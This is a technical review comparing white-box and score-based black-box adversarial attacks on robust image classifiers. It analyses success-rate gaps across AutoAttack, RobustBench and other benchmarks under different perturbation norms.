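Across all 43 networks with l-infinity defences, the loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left 54.84% accuracy on average, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss reduced the average to 48.53%. That improvement comes from the networks on which cross-entropy fails. On Mądry's network, the untargeted DLR loss was worse, leaving 46.03% accuracy against 44.56% for cross-entropy, both with five restarts.

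Although Square Attack is a weak attack, it alone reduced accuracy on five of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks below the figure reported in the defence's own paper.

### Larger images and more classes

On the ImageNet network, Square Attack succeeded on 26% of the initially correct images, while APGD with cross-entropy loss succeeded on 51%. The success rate of APGD's targeted DLR version was 30 percentage points higher than Square Attack's. On an undefended ResNet-50 with the same bound, Square Attack had fooled the network on 99.7% of images, though with 10,000 queries.

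Image size probably accounts for much of the difference from CIFAR-10. With 5,000 queries, Square Attack has about 1.6 queries for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only one for every 30 colour values of an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. It stops halfway through its schedule, when its squares are still 25 pixels wide on the ImageNet image, compared with 4 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. Fooling adversarially trained networks tends to require finer patterns than 25-pixel squares.

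This result comes from one network and 1,000 images, so the size of the ImageNet gap is uncertain. The result still supports the suspicion that close results on CIFAR-10 would not carry over to larger images.

More classes did not widen the gap in the same way. On two adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, Square Attack trailed cross-entropy APGD by 2.1 and 5.6 percentage points, and the targeted DLR version of APGD by 9.8 and 8.5.

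### What Square Attack adds to the ensemble

A weaker attack can improve an ensemble if it succeeds on images where the stronger ones fail. Suppose one attack fools a network on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on 40 of the same 100. If the first attack missed five of those 40, the two together succeed on 55.

The published figures give an upper limit on the share of images that only Square Attack broke. This limit is the lowest robust accuracy under any single white-box attack minus the robust accuracy under the full ensemble. The true share may be smaller, because FAB or the other version of APGD may have broken some of these images too.

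On the 16 networks where cross-entropy APGD works, the median limit is 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. The highest is 0.24 points, on Mądry's network and one other. On the ImageNet network, the limit is one image in 1,000.

Square Attack fooled Carmon's network on 2,306 images, the targeted version of APGD on 3,015 and the whole ensemble on 3,016. APGD therefore succeeded on at least 2,305 of the images where Square Attack did, even though the two attacks search in very different ways. It also succeeded on about 700 others.

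Square Attack could have added more on the 11 networks where cross-entropy fails, but on ten of them it could have added at most 2.2 points. On the eleventh, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, it was the strongest of the four attacks by almost 12 points. It was also often the strongest of the four on MNIST networks. Exceptions like these are the reason to include a score-based attack, since it finds almost nothing new on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

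### A later breakdown with SPSA

The results in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) show how much the choice of loss can change the measured gap. The researchers tested seven kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. They ran SPSA, a score-based attack, with 100 steps and 256 samples per gradient estimate, which takes at least 25,600 queries per image. They also ran 100-step PGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss on the raw outputs.

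The table shows four of the seven methods on a version of ResNet-18, a small network. The first three columns give robust accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, and the last two give the gap in success rate between PGD and SPSA. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to training images close to the boundary between classes. SOVR, Kanai's own method, uses a different loss on such images to increase the lead of the correct class.

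| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SPSA | Gap, cross-entropy | Gap, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| SOVR | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | −7.4 | 8.8 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | −18.6 | 9.4 |

When PGD uses cross-entropy, its lead over SPSA ranges from −18.6 to 8.3 points across the seven methods. With the margin loss, the lead ranges only from 6.2 to 9.4 points. On the GAIRAT network, SPSA easily beats PGD with cross-entropy, but PGD with the margin loss leads by about as much as it does on the other networks.

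The GAIRAT network also looks much more robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training when both are tested only with cross-entropy PGD. AutoAttack reversed the ranking, leaving 37.7% accuracy for GAIRAT and 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues attribute the misleading PGD result to very small cross-entropy gradients.

Newer training methods may make cross-entropy PGD a poorer baseline. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, trained eight CIFAR-10 networks of one design by different methods. Accuracy after 50 steps of PGD was 3.8 to 6.8 points higher than under AutoAttack, with a median difference of 5.0. In the 16 networks from 2020, the median difference between cross-entropy APGD and AutoAttack was 2.6. The gap between Square Attack and cross-entropy PGD could therefore look smaller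 on newer networks even if Square Attack had not improved.

Luo and colleagues still call AutoAttack the standard test of robustness. When they tested longer attacks, they ran its three white-box components separately but not Square Attack.

### An ensemble with no score-based attack

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let a program called AutoAE choose them instead. It starts with an empty ensemble E and repeatedly adds the attack a, run for t steps, with the highest value of

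( Q(E with a added) − Q(E) ) / t

where Q is the success rate of the ensemble on a set of images. The program therefore pays for each step only as long as it brings enough new successes. It stops when no attack adds any more or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

This greedy method works well because adding an attack to an ensemble never raises the success rate by more than adding it to part of that ensemble would. Liu and colleagues proved that, on the images used to build the ensemble, the method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and number of steps.

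AutoAE built one attack ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a single adversarially trained network. The candidate attacks were all white-box, including both versions of APGD and FAB. The team then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 of the top defences on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. AutoAE's ensembles were at least as strong as the existing ones on all but one defence.

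AutoAE's ensemble improved on AutoAttack, mostly by small margins. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks with the l-infinity norm, it reduced robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.46 points more than AutoAttack did, with a median of about 0.06. On five ImageNet networks, the difference was 0.18 to 1.44 points.

Leaving out Square Attack therefore made no measurable difference on these defences, which is consistent with how little it added in 2020. But the test provides little evidence about networks with misleading gradients, because RobustBench's rules exclude many of them.

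Liu's team also built an ensemble for the top CIFAR-10 defence and reported that it cut accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general ensemble. A 20-point difference would be surprising, because both ensembles drew on the same pool of attacks and AutoAttack had already used two of the new ensemble's four attacks on that network. The result would need independent confirmation before anyone relied on it.

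### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has since run one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set out its rules in *RobustBench* (2021). A network must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

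RobustBench fixes the l-infinity perturbation bound at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. The two CIFAR leaderboards for the l2 norm use a bound of 0.5.

RobustBench's rules exclude networks with zero gradients, where a score-based attack is most likely to beat PGD. The leaderboard's entries are therefore mostly networks on which we expect PGD to do better.

Some doubtful cases remain, so AutoAttack warns when its result may be unreliable. One sign of this is that a score-based attack does better than the white-box attacks. On the network with abrupt jumps from the 2020 evaluation, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 18.50%, more than 10 points below what the white-box attacks had left. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

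### The leaderboards in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 evaluation kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leader on RobustBench kept 66.58% by January 2022 and 73.71% as of April 2026. The 2026 leader had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and its designers used 300 million synthetic images in training. On CIFAR-100, the leading network had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and kept 42.67% under AutoAttack. An outside attack called MALT lowered that figure to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

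Outside attacks had a much larger effect on two entries that use MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The table compares the leading networks with and without MeanSparse.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leading network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
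| CIFAR-100 | Leading network | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to improve both networks' accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points. The outside attack combined APGD with BPDA, which computes gradients by replacing an operation that blocks them with a smooth approximation. Under this attack, both networks were slightly less accurate with MeanSparse than without it.

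The AutoAttack runs included Square Attack, which does not use gradients, but it did not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, the adapted APGD fooled the network on at least 218 images for which Square Attack had failed after 5,000 queries. When a defence only partly interferes with gradients, an attack that repairs them can be more effective than one that does not use them.

### Equal scores with different gaps

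The leaderboard gives one accuracy for the whole ensemble, so we cannot work out the success-rate gap from it. Even the benchmark's own runs would not directly give Square Attack's success rate on its own, because each attack gets only the images that the model still classified correctly after the previous attacks. Square Attack runs last, so its result there shows only how many additional images it made the model misclassify.

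Two networks from the 2020 evaluation had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 41.44% and 41.47%. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 55.53% on the first and 51.95% on the second, and its success rate was about 5.5 points lower on the first.

Two networks can be about equally hard to fool with a score-based attack but differ widely in accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, left 66.63% accuracy on Carmon's network and 66.88% on one that used adversarial interpolation training, with 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack left 59.53% on Carmon's network and 36.45% on the other.

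## Independent benchmarks of black-box attacks

The 2020 breakdown covered only one adversarially trained ImageNet network, and RobustBench's leaderboard gives only a combined accuracy for the newer ones. To see how a score-based attack does alone on those networks, we need independent tests of both kinds of attack, which also avoid the tuning bias of the attack papers.

### Square Attack on nine robust ImageNet networks

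In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran more than a dozen black-box attacks, which have no access to the target's weights or gradients, on nine ImageNet networks from RobustBench. Cordy had helped develop one of the transfer attacks, LGV, but none of the three had worked on Square Attack or AutoAttack. The networks range from three 2020 ResNets to large transformers and convolutional networks from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The perturbation bound was 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, as on the RobustBench leaderboard.

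The study has no separate results for PGD, so AutoAttack is the white-box reference. The next table shows success rates for three of the networks, the gap in percentage points, and Square Attack's rate as a share of AutoAttack's.

| Network | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 50.53% | 30.0 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.05% | 43.84% | 27.8 | 37% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 25.98% | 17.3 | 33% |

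Swin-L, a large vision transformer, is by far the most robust of the three networks. The gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack is nearly 13 points smaller on Swin-L than on ResNet-18, but Square Attack fools only one third as many images as AutoAttack on Swin-L, compared with two fifths as many on the least robust network.

The simple model from the tests on undefended networks fits this pattern quite well. There, a score-based attack needs some multiple of ε*, the smallest bound at which a white-box attack succeeds. Suppose the factor is the same on every network, and the logarithm of ε* follows a bell curve with the same spread on each. Then the difference

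Φ⁻¹(AutoAttack's success rate) − Φ⁻¹(Square Attack's success rate)

should be constant, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of images into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0.83 on ResNet-18, 0.84 on ResNet-50 and 0.72 on Swin-L. Using the ResNet-18 value, the model predicts success rates for Square Attack of 16.1% on ResNet-50 and 7.0% on Swin-L, close to the measured 16.05% and 8.65%. Square Attack does a little better on Swin-L than a constant factor would allow, but most of the shrinkage in points comes from there being fewer images that either attack can reach. Three networks can't test the assumptions properly.

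Djilani and colleagues offer a different explanation. They write that attacks such as Square Attack work poorly against the strongest networks because their class boundaries differ from those of the surrogate, the substitute network on which an attacker prepares adversarial examples. That may be true of transfer attacks, but Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

### What the settings do to the gap

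Square Attack had only 1,000 queries per image in this test, a fifth of what it gets in AutoAttack and a tenth of the usual budget in the attack papers. Its first squares covered 80% of the image, as they do in AutoAttack, compared with 5% in the original ImageNet tests. If the usual schedule is scaled to 1,000 queries, the squares on an image 224 pixels wide shrink from 200 pixels wide to about 13. The small budget probably weakened the attack, but the large squares may not have, because adversarially trained networks may be vulnerable to coarse patterns. Frequency maps in *BlackboxBench* show that these networks respond mainly to frequencies that undefended networks don't respond to, such as the very low ones that correspond to coarse patterns.

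In Croce and Hein's older evaluation, Square Attack had a larger budget of 5,000 queries and fooled 46% as many images as AutoAttack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, also at 4/255, compared with 37% here. The extra queries may not account for the whole difference, because the networks came from different training runs.

AutoAttack is also a stronger attack than PGD. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, PGD with automatic step size and cross-entropy loss succeeded on 51% of the images, and the full AutoAttack ensemble succeeded on 56%. If the same ratio held on the newer ResNet-50, PGD would succeed on about 40% of images and lead Square Attack by about 24 points, compared with AutoAttack's lead of 28.

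Djilani's group counts an attack as successful when the network's prediction on the altered image differs from its prediction on the original. For images that the network classified correctly at first, this is the same as the usual success rate. For images it misclassified, any change of class would count as a success, even a change to the correct one. If the test set includes such images, they would affect the rates most on ResNet-18, because weaker networks misclassify more unaltered images.

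### A 79% success rate on an undefended network

The same study reports a success rate of about 79% for Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50. This seems to conflict with the result in the paper that introduced the attack, where it failed on only 0.3% of images for such a network at a perturbation size of 4/255.

The study is inconsistent about what the 79% refers to. In one passage it is the figure for a bound of 16/255 and a doubled query budget, but a summary pairs it with the 16% measured on the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255.

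The first reading is very hard to believe. At a bound of 0.05, which is smaller than 16/255, Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every test image with an average of 73 queries, so at most 3.7% of the images can have needed more than 2,000. The average stayed below 140 even with much larger starting squares, which would still limit failures at 2,000 queries to 7%. A failure rate of 21% would need another cause, such as a faulty implementation.

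A bound of 4/255 and 1,000 queries is much more plausible. On Inception v3, which is harder to fool than ResNet-50, half of Square Attack's successes at 4/255 took no more than 391 queries. A 79% success rate after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 is therefore plausible, and most of the remaining images would be fooled before 10,000 queries. If so, the two papers agree, and their results appear to conflict because one allowed ten times as many queries as the other.

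On this reading, the gap on an undefended ResNet-50 is about 21 points at 1,000 queries and less than one point at 10,000, because Wang and colleagues measured a 99.9% success rate for PGD with automatic step size at the same bound. Adversarial training cuts Square Attack's success rate from 79% to 16%, a larger proportional drop than the white-box attack's fall from nearly 100% to 44%.

### Larger bounds and more queries

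Djilani's group repeated its tests at 8/255 and 16/255, and doubled the number of queries at 16/255. The published tables for these runs don't include Square Attack, so the closest substitute is TREMBA. It uses surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations, then runs NES on that network's inputs using the target's scores. TREMBA makes about 4,000 queries per image.

| Network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, twice the queries |
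|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 89.56% | 99.45% | 99.84% | – |
| ResNet-18, robust | 4.06% | 11.30% | 37.39% | 43.06% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 3.56% | 9.52% | 32.67% | 37.78% |
| Swin-L, robust | 1.25% | 4.02% | 16.41% | 20.46% |

TREMBA's success rate depends far more on the perturbation bound than on the query budget. Quadrupling the bound multiplies the rate by nine on the robust ResNet-50 and by 13 on Swin-L. Doubling the queries adds between 3.8 and 5.7 percentage points across the nine robust networks. Extra queries add even less at the smaller bound, where four times as many search steps raised the rate on the robust ResNet-50 only from 3.56% to 5.24%.

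Square Attack might gain more from extra queries, since it started with only a quarter as many. The study reports only that the attack exceeded 20% at 16/255 on networks with standard adversarial training, which it had already done on ResNet-18 at 4/255.

The sweep covers only black-box attacks, so it doesn't measure the gap at the larger bounds. A strong white-box attack would probably fool these networks on most images at 16/255, where TREMBA still succeeds on fewer than 40%. The gap for TREMBA could therefore be wider at 16/255 than at 4/255, the opposite of what Moon and colleagues saw on an undefended network. Both patterns are possible because PGD already succeeds on nearly 100% of images at small bounds on an undefended network, while on a robust one a larger bound lets it fool the network on many more images.

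### When a surrogate helps

TREMBA does better than Square Attack on the undefended ResNet-50, if the 79% success rate is for a perturbation limit of 4/255. It does far worse on the robust ResNet-50, where it succeeds on 3.56% of images, compared with 16.05% for Square Attack. TREMBA's surrogates were undefended networks, and an adversarially trained target mostly doesn't share their weaknesses.

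BASES attacks a group of surrogates with PGD and uses the target's scores to set each surrogate's weight. It fooled Swin-L on 1.26% of images with undefended surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones. The higher rate is above Square Attack's 8.65% and nearly half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. On the robust ResNet-18, however, it reached only 11.95%, well below Square Attack's 20.58%.

One of the robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design as Swin-L and from the same study. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained would have trouble choosing such a close match. A wrong choice can sharply reduce the success rate. On the undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates cut the success rate of BASES from 81% to 18%. Square Attack avoids this problem because it queries only the target.

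### The design of BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, covers many more query-based attacks. It reimplements 29 of them, some score-based and some using only the predicted label, in one shared framework, along with 30 transfer attacks. Each query-based attack has the same four stages: choose a starting image, query the network, generate a new perturbation, and decide whether to keep it. The attacks therefore differ only in the code for those stages, which removes many accidental differences, such as the image-scaling bug in Bandits.

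The query-based tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The targets are six CIFAR-10 networks (two adversarially trained) and eight ImageNet networks (three adversarially trained). The benchmark covers most attacks in both norms, with and without a target class, for a total of 988 score-based evaluations. The article shows the success rates in charts, and the full tables are on a website.

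Among attacks without surrogate models, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient-estimation method. Attacks that added surrogate models were stronger than either. MCG, the best of these, had a high success rate and needed few queries, and PRGF came close to it. Most score-based attacks before 2022 had either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries, but not both.

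The designers also checked whether 1,000 ImageNet images are enough by drawing five different sets, again with one image per class. The attacks ranked in the same order on every set, and their results varied little. By the designers' formula, the standard deviation of a success rate on such a set is at most 1.6 percentage points. That is small compared with the gaps on robust ImageNet networks, but larger than many of the differences between score-based attacks.

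### Newer architectures and hard images

Undefended networks vary in how hard they are to fool. For most attacks in *BlackboxBench*, a ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design) and a vision transformer were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was as hard to fool as the newer networks for some attacks, including Bandits and Parsimonious. Results from the early tests on convolutional networks may therefore not apply to other networks.

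The measure of difficulty was the average number of queries for a successful attack, divided by the success rate. An attack that succeeds on half of the images with an average of 500 queries scores the same as one that succeeds on all of them with an average of 1,000. A higher score could therefore reflect more failures, more queries per success or both, so it does not necessarily mean a wider gap.

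The transfer tests include some white-box runs because each network also served as its own surrogate. No undefended architecture, old or new, resisted those attacks. The newer architectures therefore seem to slow down score-based attacks without protecting much against gradient-based ones, so an average over older networks may understate the gap between the two. The transfer runs used a different set of ImageNet images, so we can't subtract one set of results from the other.

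PGD appears only in a few plots, alongside NES. The designers picked easy, medium and hard images for a ResNet-50 and plotted each attack's path from the original image to a chosen wrong class. NES followed a smooth curve, while PGD's path looped and crossed itself near the decision boundary. They conclude that PGD succeeds more often because it computes its direction exactly. This explanation is reasonable, but the plots are weak evidence for it because they use t-SNE to reduce hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two. t-SNE keeps nearby points together but distorts longer distances, so the shapes of the paths may be due in large part to the projection.

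In the plots of the class boundaries, images that were hard for every attack tended to lie far from any boundary, and easy images lay close to several. The hard images need a larger perturbation from any attack, so their difficulty is partly due to the network rather than the attacker's lack of access to gradients.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Adversarial training looks much weaker in *BlackboxBench* than in *RobustBlack*. *BlackboxBench* tested defended networks on ImageNet with targeted l-infinity attacks. MCG's success rate fell by only 10% to 15% compared with an undefended ResNet-50. Two attacks that see only the predicted label still succeeded on more than 70% of images.

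A targeted success is also an untargeted one, so these attacks caused errors on at least 70% of the images. AutoAttack, with full access to the gradients and no required class, had a success rate of 44% on RobustBlack's robust ResNet-50. A label-only attack with a harder goal is very unlikely to be so much stronger, so BlackboxBench probably used a larger perturbation bound or less robust networks. Its query budgets were also much larger, with some score-based attacks needing 30,000 to 40,000 queries. Its results on defended networks are therefore weak evidence about the gap at the leaderboard's bound of 4/255.

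In the benchmark, successful attacks on the adversarially trained networks needed about as many queries as successful attacks on the undefended ResNet-50, but far fewer attacks succeeded. The similar query counts support one earlier observation, that Moon and colleagues' median query counts for Parsimonious had changed just as little.

### A diffusion-based attack with no bound on the pixels

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* introduces a newer attack and uses BlackboxBench's implementations of six score-based attacks. It reports that the new attack reduces adversarially trained networks to very low accuracy after what looks like 60 to 120 queries. The attack does not obey the same limits as PGD, so this result is less remarkable than it would otherwise be.

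The attack works inside a diffusion model rather than editing pixels. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step.

1. Encode the original image as a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and run the last five steps of the generator backwards to get a noisy version of it.
2. Use a score-based attack such as ZO-signSGD to change the noisy latent, with up to 60 or 120 queries to the target. No number in the latent may move by more than 0.1.
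3. Run one step of the generator forwards, which removes some of the noise, and attack the new latent in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 until all five steps are done, then decode the latent into an image.

The attack changes the latent six times, so the true maximum is 360 or 720 queries per image. The limit of 0.1 applies to each change separately, and the final pixel difference has no limit.

For the version with 720 queries, the paper reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of 23.28 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 17 levels out of 255. The largest pixel change in an image is at least as large as the root-mean-square change, so a typical example exceeds the bounds of 4/255 and 8/255, as well as the 0.05 bound in the early ImageNet tests.

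Most of this change probably comes from passing the picture through the generator. With SimBA as the score-based attack, accuracy on undefended networks falls only from 89.4% to 79.6%, yet the pixels change by about 15 levels. Much of the difference may be lost or redrawn texture that a viewer wouldn't notice, and the method is designed to make natural-looking images. But PGD at 4/255 is not allowed to redraw anything, so the two attacks' success rates are not comparable.

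A fair white-box baseline would change the latent in the same way, but with true gradients instead of estimated ones. The paper reports no such baseline, and most of the attacks it compares against are transfer attacks.

The choice of defended networks also affects the results. All four are Inception-type networks, and none resembles the PGD-trained networks at the top of RobustBench. Three had ensemble adversarial training, which failed to stop SignHunter in 2019. The diffusion attack with 720 queries lowered the four networks' average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, a success rate of 88%. SignHunter, with 1,000 queries and changes of about 16 levels per pixel value, had reached about 87% on a network of this kind. By these crude measures, the diffusion attack is roughly as effective as SignHunter, though its images should look better.

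The order of the six score-based attacks is more surprising, because NES is usually far behind Square Attack in pixel space. With up to 720 queries, ZO-signSGD left an average accuracy of 12.1% on the eleven undefended networks, NES 12.6%, SignHunter 14.3%, Bandits 16.7%, Square Attack 24.1% and SimBA 70.8%. Here the generator turns any change in the latent into image-like structure, so Square Attack loses the advantage of its carefully chosen shapes. Methods that change the whole latent at once do better than those that change a small part of it.

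## Tests that change the norm

Most of the success rates so far come from tests with an l-infinity bound, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. Other norms limit the change across the whole image, such as its total length (l2) or the number of pixels changed (l0). The attacker then needs different information about the network, and the gap between PGD and score-based attacks changes, reversing under the l0 norm.

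### Corners and shared budgets

Suppose the loss is roughly linear near an image, with gradient g. The largest increase in the loss that each bound allows is then

- l-infinity: ε · Σ |gᵢ|
- l2: ε · √( Σ gᵢ² )
- l1: ε · max |gᵢ|

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The formula used here leaves out the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is linear, the best l-infinity perturbation changes every pixel value by the full ε. It therefore lies at a corner of the allowed box, and the attacker only needs to find the sign of each change. Real networks aren't linear, but Moon et al. and Andriushchenko et al. both found that successful perturbations still lie mostly at corners. Pixel values within ε of 0 or 1 are exceptions because they can reach the edge of the valid range before changing by the full ε. Parsimonious, SignHunter and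 Square Attack all exploit this pattern.

Under l2, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient. The attacker has to know how large each entry is as well as its sign, because any length spent on an unimportant pixel is lost to an important one. An attacker who knows every sign but spreads the change evenly over n values gets only this fraction of the best possible increase:

Σ |gᵢ| / ( √n · √( Σ gᵢ² ) )

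For a small step of fixed l2 length, changing every pixel value by the same amount, with signs matching the gradient, raises the loss by a fraction of what a step along the gradient would. This fraction is about 80% if the gradient entries are normally distributed around zero, and 32% if a tenth of the entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. Successful l2 perturbations tend to concentrate on small parts of the image, so spreading the change evenly can make an attack less effective.

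SignHunter spreads its change evenly across the image. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so an l2 bound of 3 allows a change of 3/28, or about 0.1, per pixel, compared with 0.3 under the l-infinity bound in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, the l2 bound allows 2.3 levels out of 255, compared with 12 under the l-infinity bound, and on ImageNet it allows about 0.01, compared with 0.05.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran four score-based attacks on undefended networks under both the l-infinity and l2 norms, with 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the failure rates for three of them. The fourth, ZO-signSGD, failed about as often as NES under l-infinity and more often under l2.

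| Dataset | SignHunter, l-infinity | SignHunter, l2 | Bandits, l-infinity | Bandits, l2 | NES, l-infinity | NES, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 4% | 68% | 59% | 63% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 21% | 95% | 39% | 37% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 23% | 7% | 11% | 26% | 42% |

On ImageNet, SignHunter beats Bandits under l-infinity but loses to it under l2, where Bandits can use its estimate of the size of each gradient entry. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's CIFAR-10 results for Bandits are hard to believe. Bandits failed on 95% of images at a bound of 12 levels, yet in Moon's test it fooled an adversarially trained network on 38.6% of images at a bound of 8. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss function, and the settings may not have suited real networks.

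These tests included the single-step FGSM but not PGD. Under the l2 bound on CIFAR-10, FGSM failed on 32% of images and the score-based SignHunter on 21%. Both attacks spread their change evenly here, which is a handicap under this bound, and FGSM takes only one step. A normal l2 PGD attack follows the gradient itself and would probably do much better.

### Square Attack on undefended networks

The l2 version of Square Attack finds where to perturb the image by trial and error, shifting some of the perturbation from one window to another. The l2 norms of separate windows combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so if one window's perturbation has norm 3 and another's has norm 4, erasing the second lets the first grow to 5. The pattern the attack adds has two peaks of opposite sign and fades with distance from them.

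This pattern affects the success rate as well as the number of queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, the l2 attack failed on 0.7% of images with the usual pattern and on 3.3% when each value in the pattern had its own random sign. In the l-infinity ablation, every version of the attack fooled the network on every image.

The next table compares failure rates on the same ImageNet networks under both norms.

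| Attack | Bound | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | l-infinity, 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | l-infinity, 4/255 | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Square Attack | l2, 5 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Bandits | l2, 5 | 9.8% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| SimBA | l2, 5 | 35.5% | 12.7% | 7.9% |

On Inception v3, Square Attack's failure rate rises from 0.3% under an l-infinity bound of 0.05 to 7.1% under l2. Most of this increase may come from the smaller perturbation allowed under l2. Changing every value in the image by 0.05 gives an l2 length of about 26, five times the l2 bound. With an l-infinity bound of 4/255, which allows an l2 length of about 8, Square Attack fails nearly as often as it does under l2. Having to choose where to concentrate the perturbation therefore seems to raise Square Attack's failure rate only slightly on undefended networks.

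Under this l2 bound, PGD can beat Square Attack by at most 7.1 percentage points on Inception v3 and by less than one point on the other two networks. SimBA could trail PGD by much more because it never revises a step. Once its perturbation reaches a length of 5, it makes no more progress, even if it has queries left.

Targeted l2 attacks are much harder. On Inception v3, with up to 60,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, SimBA on 25.5% and Bandits on 24.5%. Under l-infinity, the targeted Square Attack succeeded on every image, though with up to 100,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues used only 200 images for the l2 test because it took a lot of computation, so Square Attack failed on 18 more images than Bandits, a difference close to what chance could produce. The test didn't include a white-box attack, but one that succeeded on every image would have a success rate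 24.5 to 33.5 points higher than these attacks.

### The l2 rows of the AutoAttack evaluation

Croce and Hein made the direct comparison with PGD in their 2020 evaluation, which included six networks trained to resist l2 perturbations. The table shows five of these and, for comparison, two trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. Engstrom's networks all come from Mądry's lab. Accuracies are percentages, the gap is the difference in success rate, and the last column gives the number of images on which Square Attack fooled the network for every 100 on which APGD with cross-entropy did.

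| Network | Bound | Clean | Square Attack | APGD | Gap | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom's, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.03 | 58.12 | 51.72 | 7.4 | 82 |
| Engstrom's, CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 90.83 | 80.92 | 69.62 | 12.4 | 47 |
| Augustin's, CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 91.08 | 83.10 | 74.70 | 9.2 | 49 |
| Rice's, CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 88.67 | 79.01 | 68.58 | 11.8 | 48 |
| Ding's, CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 88.02 | 76.99 | 66.21 | 12.2 | 51 |
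| Engstrom's, ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 63.4 | 46.8 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 51 |
| Engstrom's, ImageNet | l2, 3 | 55.3 | 46.6 | 31.5 | 27.3 | 37 |

Square Attack does far worse relative to APGD under l2 than under l-infinity. Under l2, it fools about half as many images as APGD on the four CIFAR-10 networks, whereas under l-infinity it fooled 76% to 86% as many on the 16 networks where cross-entropy APGD worked well. The gaps in success rate alone make the change of norm look fairly unimportant, especially on ImageNet, but bounds in different norms are not equally hard to attack within. On Engstrom's CIFAR-10 networks, APGD succeeds on 41% of images at the l-infinity bound and only 23% at the l2 bound, so there is less room for a gap under l2.

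The ratio also has a weakness, because it tends to fall when both attacks can fool fewer images. The bell-curve measure from the discussion of *RobustBlack* corrects for this, because it stays constant if the score-based attack always needs the same multiple of the white-box attack's perturbation. It is 0.20 under l-infinity and 0.50 under l2 on Engstrom's CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.67 and 0.83 on the ImageNet networks. The l2 norm does seem to put Square Attack at a greater disadvantage, clearly on CIFAR-10 and more modestly on ImageNet, where Square Attack is already far behind under l-infinity.

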